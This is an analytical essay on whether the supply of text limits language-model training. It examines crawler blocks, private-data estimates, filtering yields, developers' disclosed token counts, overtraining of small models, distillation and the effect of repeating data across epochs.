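Not all text on the web is available to developers. *The AI Revolution Is Running Out of Data* (2024), a Nature feature by Nicola Jones, reports a count by Shayne Longpre and colleagues of websites that restrict crawlers. In the best and most heavily used web sources in three common training sets, these sites' share of tokens rose from less than 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. Publishers also went to court. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and eight other American newspapers filed a similar suit the following April.

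Losing a third of the best sources would hurt, but it would change the total by far less than the tenfold width of Epoch AI's interval. Developers also keep the copies they already have, so a block mostly affects new text and newcomers, and it can have had little effect on runs that developers prepared in 2023. Longpre nevertheless told Nature that he strongly suspected the shortage was already starting to be felt.

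Private text is far more abundant on paper. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the text on closed platforms by taking the stock of a few large ones and dividing by their share of web traffic. Facebook's numbers imply a total of 3,000 trillion tokens and Reddit's imply 140 trillion, so their average of 760 trillion means little. For messaging apps, they estimated more than 1,000 trillion tokens. (They convert an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, although their own ratio of 0.8 words per token would make it about 7.)

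Any one developer could use very little of this text. Different companies hold it, users did not write it for training, and much of it is short and repetitive. Meta could draw on its own platforms, but a competitor could not. OpenAI told Nature that it used partnerships to obtain non-public data, but did not say how much. Paying people to write would be too expensive to be a substitute. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

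Transcribed speech is easier to bound. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. Speech runs at 100 to 160 words a minute, which is about 2 to 3 tokens a second. Ten years of uploads at that rate would contain 20 to 30 trillion tokens if somebody were talking the whole time. Music, silence, repetition and idle chatter would reduce this considerably. What remains could still matter to a developer with access to it, since the public English corpora have only 4 to 5 trillion distinct tokens each. (The paper's estimate of 1,350 trillion tokens for video counts each second as a picture worth 30 tokens, so it says nothing about the amount of speech.)

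### Does a low yield mean that good text is scarce?

DCLM-Baseline kept 1.6% of its raw pool, but this figure overstates the shortage of good text because most of the discarded documents added nothing to the supply. The pool has 200 billion documents, while Common Crawl has only 75 billion unique addresses, so well over half of the documents must come from repeat visits to the same addresses. Of the remaining pages, more than half are not in English, and many are spam.

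In the last step, developers choose what share of documents to keep, and the best share depends on the length of the run. Li and colleagues found that keeping the top 10% of documents gave an average score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. But they trained these models on only 138 billion tokens. At that length, even a very strict filter leaves plenty of text, so there is no reason to keep lower-ranked documents. A run of 15 trillion tokens on DCLM-Baseline would have to go through its 1 trillion distinct tokens about 15 times.

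Developers who plan longer runs therefore tend to filter less strictly. The RefinedWeb team wanted 3 to 6 trillion tokens and rejected a stricter combination of filters that gave slightly better results because it would have left too little text. FineWeb's builders left out a punctuation rule that improved scores but removed 30% of the text. Su and colleagues kept over four times as much distinct text in their dataset, Nemotron-CC, as DCLM-Baseline did, and a model trained on it got almost the same MMLU score. Looser filtering may not be the only reason for that result, since 30% of their dataset was rewritten text. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% in their test for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained for the same length.

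The amount of text left after filtering thus depends partly on how strict a developer chooses to be. Loosening the filters raises the yield from about 1 trillion distinct tokens of English to 4 or 5 trillion. To get more than that, the developer needs other languages, PDFs, private sources or a better crawl. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, so they may have had considerably more text than the public corpora contain.

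The best text was scarce at any setting. When Su and colleagues sorted their 4.4 trillion tokens into five grades by how much each grade helped a model, the top two made up 24%, or just over 1 trillion tokens. Medium-quality text was the largest group, at 46%. A developer who needed several trillion more tokens of English could find them, but most would be worse than the top trillion.

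## How many tokens did developers say they trained on?

Meta reported 2 trillion training tokens for Llama 2 in July 2023 and about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025. The rise suggests that developers could find far more text when they wanted it, though the 40 trillion include images and video. Scout's run was also smaller than that of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. It used more tokens but only about a ninth of the compute.

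### The disclosed counts

The table lists well-known large models whose developers published a token count. The parameter and token counts come from the developers' technical reports and model cards, and compute is calculated as 6 × active parameters × tokens.

| Model (developer) | Date | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter | Implied FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
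| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 70 | 2 | 29 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 180 | 3.5 | 19 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | June 2024 | 72 | 7 | 97 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 72 | 18 | 250 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 37 | 14.8 | 400 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
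| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | March 2025 | 27 | 14 | 520 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 17 | about 40 | 2,400 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 17 | about 22 | 1,300 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | April 2025, still training | 288 | over 30 | over 100 | over 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 22 | 36 | 1,600 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
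| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 32 | 15.5 | 480 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | July 2025 | 32 | 23 | 720 | 4.4 × 10^24 |

For some of these models, the reported chip time provides a rough check on the token count. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1.72 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips for the 70-billion-parameter model. To complete 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, the chips must have averaged about 43% of their peak speed, which is normal for a well-run job.

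Meta's model card for Scout and Maverick, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, lists 5.0 million H100 chip-hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of what Meta has published, divides tokens by hours and gets 8 to 9 million tokens per chip-hour for both. The two models have the same number of active parameters, so they should process tokens at about the same rate. The similar results make it likely that Scout did process almost twice as many tokens as Maverick.

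The hours also give a rough upper limit on Scout's compute. Meta reported that its chips averaged 390 trillion operations per second while training Behemoth. At that speed, 5.0 million hours would be 7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B.

### Tokens that are not text

Meta describes the Llama 4 counts as "multimodal data", so they include images as well as text. Models of this kind convert each image into tokens and process them in the same sequence as the text. Meta has not disclosed how many of Scout's 40 trillion tokens were text. Google's count for Gemma 3 also includes images. The figures for Llama 2, Falcon and Llama 3.1 405B cover text only.

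The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gave Meta credit for stating the total number of tokens for Llama 4. It gave no credit for the mix of languages, the mix of subjects or the sources of synthetic text, because Meta had not disclosed them.

In its announcement of the models, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta said the training mixture had more than 30 trillion tokens, with ten times as many multilingual tokens as Llama 3. About 8% of Llama 3's mix was multilingual, or roughly 1.2 trillion tokens, so Llama 4 would have had about 12 trillion. If the whole mixture was only a little over 30 trillion, that leaves about 18 trillion for English, code, images and video together. Llama 3 already had about 14 trillion tokens of English and code. Most of the increase may therefore have come from other languages, images and video,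 with little growth in English text and code.

That calculation is uncertain because it is unclear what "more than 30 trillion" refers to. The figure follows a description of Behemoth's training, and *The Llama 4 Herd* treats it as Behemoth's own count, separate from those for Scout and Maverick. Meta may instead have meant a pool shared by the whole family. In that case, Maverick saw only part of the pool, while Scout either saw some of it more than once or received extra data later in training. The table's row for Behemoth uses the first reading.

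### Tokens of different lengths

Even for text alone, the average length of a token depends on the developer's tokenizer, a program with a list of character sequences that it treats as single tokens. A tokenizer with a longer list usually splits the same passage into fewer tokens. Llama 2's list had 32,000 entries and Llama 3's had 128,000. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, on a sample of English, the average token grew from 3.17 characters with Llama 2's tokenizer to 3.94 with Llama 3's.

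At those rates, the older tokenizer would have divided Llama 3's training text into about 19 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. The amount of text rose almost tenfold between the two models, while the token count rose less than eightfold. Qwen2.5's tokenizer has about 152,000 entries, so its token counts are probably more comparable to Llama 3's than to Llama 2's. Tokenizer differences of around a quarter matter when comparing 14.8 trillion tokens with 15.6 trillion, but they are small compared with a twentyfold rise.

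### Datasets, repeats and inherited training

Some developers report the size of a dataset, while others report the number of tokens a model processed. The Falcon team did not repeat or give extra weight to any text, so the two numbers are the same for Falcon-180B. Touvron and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, but repeated their most factual sources to give the model more knowledge. Meta later reported in its Llama 3 paper that the Llama 2 corpus had 1.8 trillion tokens. The difference of 0.2 trillion could come from the repeated text, though Meta does not explain it.

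Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes a dataset that grew from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens. The Qwen team cut back on shopping pages, social media and entertainment, which are overrepresented on the web, and gave more weight to technology, science and academic research. It also added text written by its earlier models, especially in mathematics and code. Giving some text more weight and adding model-written text can both raise a token count without new human writing. The report does not give the number of unique tokens.

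Models can also build on other models' training. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model that started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on 7 trillion tokens and was then trained on another 4.5 trillion, so its count could fairly be either 4.5 trillion or 11.5 trillion. Maverick learned partly from Behemoth's predictions during pretraining, so its figure of 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP leaves out the compute used to produce them.

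For these reasons, the counts since Llama 3 are better used as a measure of training length, and none of them can be read as an amount of distinct human text.

### Higher counts in smaller runs

From Llama 2 70B to Scout, training tokens rose 20-fold, but active parameters fell from 70 billion to 17 billion, so compute rose only about fivefold. At the growth rate in Epoch AI's trend for frontier models, compute would have risen about 17-fold over the same period. Scout was not a frontier-sized run, even by 2024 standards.

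The Qwen models followed a similar path. Alibaba went from 3 trillion tokens for Qwen1.5 in early 2024 to 7 trillion for Qwen2, 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 and 36 trillion for Qwen3 in April 2025. From Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the largest open model kept its 72 billion parameters, so compute rose in step with tokens. Then the team doubled the tokens again but moved its flagship to a mixture-of-experts design with 22 billion active parameters, and compute fell by about 40%. (The 36 trillion tokens are a figure for the family. In *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, the compute estimates for three much smaller Qwen3 models use the same number.)

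A high token count is therefore poor evidence of a large run. It shows only that the developer could assemble that many tokens of some kind and expected the later ones to be worth the compute. Alibaba multiplied its supply by 12 in little more than a year while the public web hardly grew, so the increase must have come from better collection and filtering, from repeats and from synthetic text.

Alibaba had also left text unused. While preparing Qwen2, the team built a dataset of 12 trillion tokens and a better one of 7 trillion. It trained only its smallest model, with half a billion parameters, on the larger set. It used the 7 trillion tokens for the others because it doubted that more data would necessarily help and wanted to keep training costs down. Training the 72-billion-parameter model on all 12 trillion would have added about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 70%, to the run. This rules out a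 hard limit at 7 trillion tokens but fits a soft limit quite well, since the team might have trained for longer if the other 5 trillion tokens had been as good as the 7 trillion it used.

Llama 2 and Falcon-180B, the two large models from 2023, show less sign of a text shortage. Touvron and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens as a good compromise between performance and cost, and the loss of every Llama 2 model was still falling when training ended. They also left out all data from Meta's own products. By Llama 4, Meta was using public posts from Facebook and Instagram and people's conversations with its assistant, so it clearly wanted more data by then. The Falcon team trained Falcon-180B on about 2.9 trillion tokens of web text, which left some 2 trillion of RefinedWeb's 5 trillion tokens unused.

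### Why several models stayed near 15 trillion tokens

DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2 were each trained on between 14 and 15.5 trillion tokens, about the same as Llama 3.1 405B a year or so earlier. Given the compute used to train these models, a limited stock of good text is unlikely to explain the size of the runs.

If developers had had plenty of compute but only 15 trillion tokens, they would have trained models with many more active parameters. Meta had trained such a model, Llama 3.1 405B, using about 12 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, on almost the same number of tokens. Fifteen trillion tokens were evidently enough for a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and none of the three later models used nearly that much compute.

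The three models were also overtrained. For a model as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, Nesov's estimate implies an optimum of about 240 tokens per active parameter, and Abnar and colleagues' formula implies about 130. At 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the optimum would be 8 to 12 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion. Gemma 3 27B, a dense model, was trained on 520 tokens per parameter, 13 times the optimal ratio that Meta found for Llama 3. Google used the extra text to get a small model that is cheap to run. A developer that was short of text would have trained a larger model on fewer tokens.

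Limited compute is a simpler explanation. DeepSeek pretrained on 2,048 chips for a little under two months, while Llama 3.1 405B used up to 16,000 chips. Doubling the tokens would have taken DeepSeek's whole cluster almost two more months. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K2, was also a much smaller company than Meta or Google. Google had far more computing power, but it intended Gemma as a family of small open models and kept its largest runs for Gemini. Gemma's token count is therefore weak evidence of what limited Google.

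Other developers trained on well over 15 trillion tokens. Z.ai released GLM-4.5 in the same month as Kimi K2, with the same 32 billion active parameters, and trained it on 23 trillion tokens. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion. These counts don't prove that Moonshot AI could have bought or collected 8 trillion more tokens as good as the ones it had. The company described high-quality human text as increasingly scarce and rewrote some of its best sources so that it could use them more than once. The quality of the remaining text may well have affected when Moonshot stopped training. But Moonshot could have made its 3 × 10^24 FLOP run several times larger on the same 15.5 trillion tokens by training a bigger model.

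### Behemoth as a harder case

This argument works less well for Behemoth, the only model in the table with more compute than Llama 3.1 405B. In *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, an online forum discussion from the day of the announcement, one participant estimated Behemoth's training compute at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At the speed Meta reported, 32,000 chips would take about a month and a half to do that much computation. The participant believed that Meta had at least 100,000 H100s by then and asked why it had not attempted a much bigger training run.

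Behemoth activates about one-eighth of its parameters, and for that design Nesov's multiple gives 120 tokens per active parameter. Its 288 billion active parameters would need about 35 trillion tokens, close to what Meta reported. So the run was balanced, unlike DeepSeek-V3's, which used far more text than its size required. A run on 128,000 chips for three months would have used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. With that much compute, the best model of the same design would have had 750 billion active parameters and needed 90 trillion tokens.

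The participant argued that Meta could have reached that total by training on its 30 trillion tokens three times, since Muennighoff and colleagues had found that repeating data a few times did almost no harm. A second participant objected that those experiments had used at most 178 billion unique tokens, about 170 times fewer than Behemoth's. The experiments had also used dense models and ordinary web text, whereas much of Meta's data may have been social media posts, which are short and often nearly identical. The second participant added that Meta might have tried repeating its data and found that it did not help enough. The first participant replied that these doubts would matter for 10 or 20 passes but hardly for three.

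The first participant has the stronger argument on loss, because three passes are well within the range where repetition was nearly harmless, and nobody in the discussion had contrary evidence. The objection about social media posts still has some force. If Meta had to add a lot of weak text to reach 30 trillion tokens, it had less good text than the total suggests, and repeating the weak text would help little. Meta did not explain the size of the run in its announcement, and the idea that it could have used 128,000 chips for a single job was an outsider's assumption. Behemoth is equally consistent with a soft limit on text and with trouble getting a very large cluster to work.

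### Closed models and the GPT-4 leak

Most of the disclosed counts are for models that anyone can download, while the companies behind the largest runs published almost no details. OpenAI did not give a token count for GPT-4 or GPT-4.5, and the GPT-4 technical report omits the model's size, its training compute and how the dataset was built. Anthropic, Google and xAI have not published counts for Claude, Gemini and Grok 3 either. The link between high token counts and modest compute may therefore partly reflect which companies disclose their counts. Without an official figure, a closed run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP could have used 30 trillion tokens or 100 trillion.

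A leak that circulated in July 2023 put GPT-4's training run at about 13 trillion tokens, the best-known figure for a closed model. OpenAI has never confirmed it, and it deserves no more confidence than the 280 billion active parameters reported for the same model. Together, the two figures imply about 46 tokens per active parameter, which is plausible for a mixture-of-experts model from 2022 but only weak evidence that the leak is accurate.

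According to the leak, the 13 trillion tokens included two passes through ordinary text and four through code. If so, GPT-4 had at most 6.5 trillion unique tokens, and fewer if code was a large share. OpenAI would then have been repeating text in 2022, while the Falcon team was building RefinedWeb from the public web alone. OpenAI may have preferred repeating good text to adding worse text, or its tools for collecting web pages may have been less developed.

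If the leak is right and GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, Llama 2's 2 trillion was far behind the frontier when Meta published the figure, and much of the twentyfold rise was open developers catching up with OpenAI. The highest known count would have risen only about threefold from GPT-4 to Scout, over some two and a half years, and Scout's count includes images and video.

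## What does the heavy overtraining of small models show?

In April 2025 Alibaba released a model with 0.6 billion parameters that it had trained on about 36 trillion tokens. That is 60,000 tokens per parameter, or 3,000 times the Chinchilla ratio. Such a high ratio is compatible with a shortage of text, because training does not use text up. Once a developer has collected 36 trillion tokens for its largest model, it needs only more compute to train a small one on them too.

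### The ratios

| Model (developer) | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Implied FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 8 | 15 | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| SmolLM2 (Hugging Face) | 1.7 | 11 | 6,500 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Qwen2-0.5B (Alibaba) | 0.5 | 12 | 24,000 | 3.6 × 10^22 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (Alibaba) | 0.5 | 18, if it had the whole set | 36,000 | 5.4 × 10^22 |
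| Qwen3-0.6B (Alibaba) | 0.6 | 36 | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

Most of these token counts are firm. According to Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), every model in the family, including the smallest, was trained on over 30 trillion tokens of general text, about 5 trillion of higher quality and hundreds of billions from long documents. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) gives both the 11 trillion tokens and a compute figure of around 10^23 FLOP, which agrees with the usual rule for estimating compute from parameters and tokens. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta for Llama 3 8B's 15 trillion tokens.

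The training-token count for Qwen2.5-0.5B is less certain. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* describes an 18-trillion-token dataset and seven model sizes, but doesn't give a count for each size. Ben Allal and colleagues list 18 trillion for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the count for the smaller model is probably the same. In the previous generation, though, Alibaba trained its smallest model on a different dataset from the others.

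### Why developers train small models for so long

Running a trained model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, so a smaller model saves compute each time it runs. But it needs more training to reach the same loss as a larger model. Sardana and colleagues calculate when the extra training is worthwhile. In one of their examples, customers will run 5 trillion tokens through the model over its lifetime, and the developer can choose between two models with the same predicted loss.

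| | 30 billion parameters, 1.56 trillion training tokens | 16.4 billion parameters, 3.27 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training (FLOP) | 2.8 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Use (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Total (FLOP) | 5.8 × 10^23 | 4.9 × 10^23 |

The smaller model costs 15% more to train and 45% less to run, which reduces the total cost by 16%. The savings from running it offset the extra training cost after about 1.5 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models together generated 100 billion words a day. At that rate, 1.5 trillion tokens would take 12 days.

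The example uses the original Chinchilla constants, which contain a fitting error that Besiroglu and colleagues later found. The corrected constants change the sizes but not the conclusion. Under the corrected constants, matching the 30-billion-parameter model's predicted loss with the least training compute would take a 48-billion-parameter model trained on 0.9 trillion tokens. A 24-billion-parameter model trained on 2.2 trillion tokens would reach the same loss and use about 24% less compute over its lifetime.

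The case for small models is stronger when measured in dollars than in FLOP. Models generate text one token at a time, which uses chips very inefficiently. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training but only 1% when generating text. In the same example, the cheapest choice is then a model much like Llama 3 8B, with 8.6 billion parameters trained on 12.1 trillion tokens (1,400 per parameter). It cuts the total cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million.

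Device memory also limits the size of the smallest models. Alibaba designed its two smallest Qwen2 models for devices such as phones, earphones and smart glasses, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report*. When a model has to fit on a phone, its developer cannot add parameters, so longer training is one of the few ways left to improve it.

Villalobos and colleagues also ask how much overtraining would be most profitable. In their model, a developer divides a fixed compute budget between training and serving customers, who buy more tokens when the model is better or the price is lower. The most profitable ratio of training tokens to parameters is close to the Chinchilla ratio if demand responds only weakly to price, and about 5 times that ratio if demand responds more strongly. If demand is very sensitive to both price and quality, it reaches about 100 times the Chinchilla ratio for a run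 of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. They consider 5 times reasonable for frontier models. Llama 3 8B was trained at close to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Their model leaves out the cost of collecting text, which matters for the largest runs. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 100 times the Chinchilla ratio would need about 130 trillion tokens, several times more than any developer has reported. Overtraining at this ratio was easy for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the supply of text would have limited it at the frontier.

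### Does this mean that text was plentiful?

The argument that developers short of text would not have overtrained small models so heavily has some merit. A developer with only a few trillion tokens could not have reached these token counts without repeating its text many times. Epoch AI also noted in 2024 that leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and it expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck.

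But training small models did not reduce the text available for large ones. Alibaba trained eight Qwen3 models on the same 36 trillion tokens, so together they processed 288 trillion. The smallest took less than 3% of the compute used for the flagship, and Llama 3 8B took about 2% of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. Because these runs reused an existing dataset and needed little extra compute, a developer could have done them even if it badly wanted more text for its flagship.

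The heavy overtraining of small models shows that datasets of 15 trillion and later 36 trillion tokens existed, though trillions of the tokens in the larger one came from Alibaba's own models. It doesn't show whether those datasets were large enough for a much larger model. At Llama 3 8B's ratio of tokens to parameters, a 405-billion-parameter model would need 760 trillion tokens. At the compute-optimal ratios, 36 trillion tokens are enough for a dense run of about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, or for a mixture-of-experts run of 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 120 tokens per active parameter.

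The Qwen3 family as a whole is better evidence than its smallest member. Its eight models have 85 billion active parameters between them, so training them took about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost as much as the estimate for GPT-4. If Alibaba had put all of that into one model on the same text, the model would still have had about 420 tokens per active parameter, well above even the highest estimate of the optimum. Alibaba had enough text for a run nearly four times the size of its flagship's and chose to make a range of models. (It may not have been able to use all of those chips on a single job.)

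Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had a harder time finding enough text for SmolLM2. It trained the model on 11 trillion tokens, about two passes through the data it had collected. The English web text came from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, which together have only about 1.2 trillion distinct tokens. Mathematical text was much scarcer. The two leading public collections had 12 billion and 40 billion tokens, and Ben Allal and colleagues gave their small size as one reason models trained on them did poorly. The team then searched pages containing 6.5 trillion tokens to build a new collection of up to 54 billion. Even a 1.7-billion-parameter model can therefore run short of a particular kind of text, at least when its developer relies on public data.

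### Small models should run short first

However, a smaller model trains on more tokens for a given amount of compute. Spending the compute of Llama 3.1 405B on a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 790 trillion tokens, more than the indexed web is likely to hold. Nesov concludes in *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* that small models will reach the limits of text first. He also observes that developers had not, "for some reason", trained their small models on much more text than their large ones.

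The published counts mostly support him. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for both the smallest and the largest Llama 3 models, and Alibaba used 36 trillion for every Qwen3 model. *Gemma 2* (2024), however, reports that Google used less text for smaller models, with 13 trillion tokens for the 27-billion-parameter model, 8 trillion for the 9-billion model and 2 trillion for the 2-billion model. *Small Language Models* (2024), a survey of models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, found that the larger ones were generally trained on more text. Qwen2-0.5B is an exception, but Alibaba saw no significant improvement from the extra text, which it obtained by loosening its filtering.

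Equal token counts within a family could mean that the developer had used all the text it had. That would fit a shortage, since a developer with unlimited good text might well have trained its small models for longer. But Meta could have trained Llama 3 8B for longer without new text, by going through the same 15 trillion tokens four times. Muennighoff and colleagues had found that four passes over the same text were almost as good as using fresh text. The three additional passes would have taken about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6% of the flagship's compute.

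Training on more text would probably have helped only a little. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, four times as many fresh tokens would lower the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model by about 0.6%, while using the same compute to make the model four times larger would lower it by about 3.3%. So it isn't very surprising that Meta stopped where it did, even if it had more text available.

### What else limits overtraining

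Longer training keeps helping at least to a point well beyond Llama 3 8B's ratio. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, without repeating any text. The loss of the smallest was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and they saw no plateau in the larger ones, which they trained on at most 1,000 tokens per parameter. But the gains were smaller than a formula fitted to ordinary runs would predict, so the 0.6% above may be too high. Google complained in *Gemma 2* that developers of small models were using up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the best results by less than 1 or 2%. None of these studies tested a ratio close to Qwen3-0.6B's 60,000 tokens per parameter.

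Very long pretraining may also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took copies of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on general benchmarks, roughly level with a copy trained on 1.5 trillion.

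Copies from a single run also differ in learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Springer and colleagues therefore trained separate models with 15 to 90 million parameters, each to the end of its own schedule. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and after a certain point this damage outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining. Gentler fine-tuning postpones the problem, but the model adapts less to its new task.

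This is a reason for caution with very small models, but it probably did not hold back many developers. The harm to OLMo-1B appeared at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, above the ratio for Llama 3 8B. Springer and colleagues found no harm in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Alibaba increased its training from 24,000 tokens per parameter for its smallest Qwen2 model to 60,000 for its smallest Qwen3 model, so it either did not see much harm or found a way to avoid it when fine-tuning.

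### Distillation in place of more tokens

Developers can also get more out of each token through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a "teacher", usually a larger model. The student is trained to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities for the next token, whereas in ordinary pretraining the only target is the token that comes next in the text. If the teacher gives several words substantial probability, the student can learn that they are all plausible from one example instead of seeing each word in a similar sentence.

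In a test for *Gemma 2*, Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, with and without distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks with distillation and 60.3 without it. In another of Google's comparisons, a distilled model with 400 million parameters predicted text about as well as an ordinary one with 1 billion. Nesov reads this as a sign that distillation gives similar results with half the tokens, but the comparison varied the size of the student model, not the amount of text.

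Google had more text than it used to train its two smaller models, although it wrote that it used distillation "to simulate training beyond the number of available tokens". It trained the 2-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens and the 9-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion, when it had at least 13 trillion for the largest model. With a teacher three times the student's size, producing the teacher's predictions takes as much compute as training the student. For the 9-billion-parameter model, Google could have used that compute to train on another 8 trillion tokens, at least 5 trillion of which it already had, but it evidently expected distillation to help more.

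A teacher that needs less compute may do nearly as well. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found, in experiments with up to 300 billion training tokens, that even a weak teacher could improve a stronger student, and that a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters could work better than one with 8 billion. Meta combined distillation with another shortcut for Llama 3.2 1B. According to Ben Allal and colleagues, Meta cut down an 8-billion-parameter model and trained the result on 9 trillion tokens, 6 trillion fewer than it had used for Llama 3 8B.

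## How far can the same text be repeated?

A developer that runs short of new text can train on its old text again. In the best-known experiments, repeated text helped almost as much as new text for up to four epochs, and the gains faded after about 16. But these experiments used thousands of times less compute than the largest runs of 2023–2025, and later work suggests that how much many repeats help depends heavily on the model's size and training method.

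### Four epochs and forty-four

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, on as many as 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. Most of the text came from C4. In the central comparison, they held model size and compute fixed and changed only the amount of unique text. Their largest models had 8.7 billion parameters and processed 178 billion tokens. They trained some of these on 178 billion unique tokens and others on several passes through a subset of that text, reshuffled for each pass.

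In this comparison, four epochs raised the loss by only 0.5%. The researchers also tested the models on 19 language tasks. In the table, a score of 0 means random guessing.

| Unique tokens (billions) | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 178 | 1 | 26.2 |
| 88 | 2 | 26.3 |
| 44 | 4 | 26.8 |
| 25 | 7 | 23.5 |
| 13 | 14 | 22.4 |
| 4 | 44 | 18.3 |

Each score comes from a single model, so small differences mean little. The model trained for three epochs scored 24.3, lower than the one trained for four. At smaller sizes, the team trained five copies of each model, which makes the averages more reliable. With 4.2 billion parameters, the average was 22.1 after one epoch, 22.8 after four and 15.2 after 44. The pattern was similar on OSCAR, a noisier collection of web text.

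### The formula for repeated text

To turn these results into a formula, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that a model learns a fixed share of what is left to learn from a text each time it reads it. Every pass is then worth a little less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives, approximately:

D' = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. D' is the "effective" data, the number of fresh tokens that would have been worth as much as the unique tokens and their repeats together. It replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The researchers estimated it from 182 of their runs as 15.4, usually rounded to 15.

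When the number of repeats, R, is much smaller than R*, the formula gives almost U × (1 + R), so repeated text counts almost as much as fresh text. As R grows, D' approaches but never exceeds U × (1 + R*), or 16 times the unique text. After 15 repeats, another pass is worth only 37% as much as fresh text.

Llama 3's training set had about 15 trillion tokens. If all of them were unique, the formula with R* = 15 would give these values, in trillions of tokens:

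| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent in fresh tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | – |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 97% |
| 4 | 60 | 56 | 91% |
| 8 | 120 | 99 | 80% |
| 16 | 240 | 157 | 63% |
| 40 | 600 | 223 | 36% |
| No limit | No limit | 240 | – |

Training on a 15-trillion-token dataset for four epochs instead of one adds the equivalent of 41 trillion fresh tokens and requires training on 45 trillion more tokens. Going from 16 epochs to 40 requires training on 360 trillion more tokens but adds the equivalent of only 66 trillion fresh ones.

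### Models too large for their text

The full formula discounts excess parameters in the same way as repeated tokens. A dataset supports about one parameter for every 20 unique tokens. Each parameter beyond that number adds less than the one before, and this decline is faster than for repeated tokens, with a constant of 5.3 instead of 15.4. A developer with a fixed amount of text should therefore divide extra compute between more epochs and a larger model, with somewhat more going to epochs.

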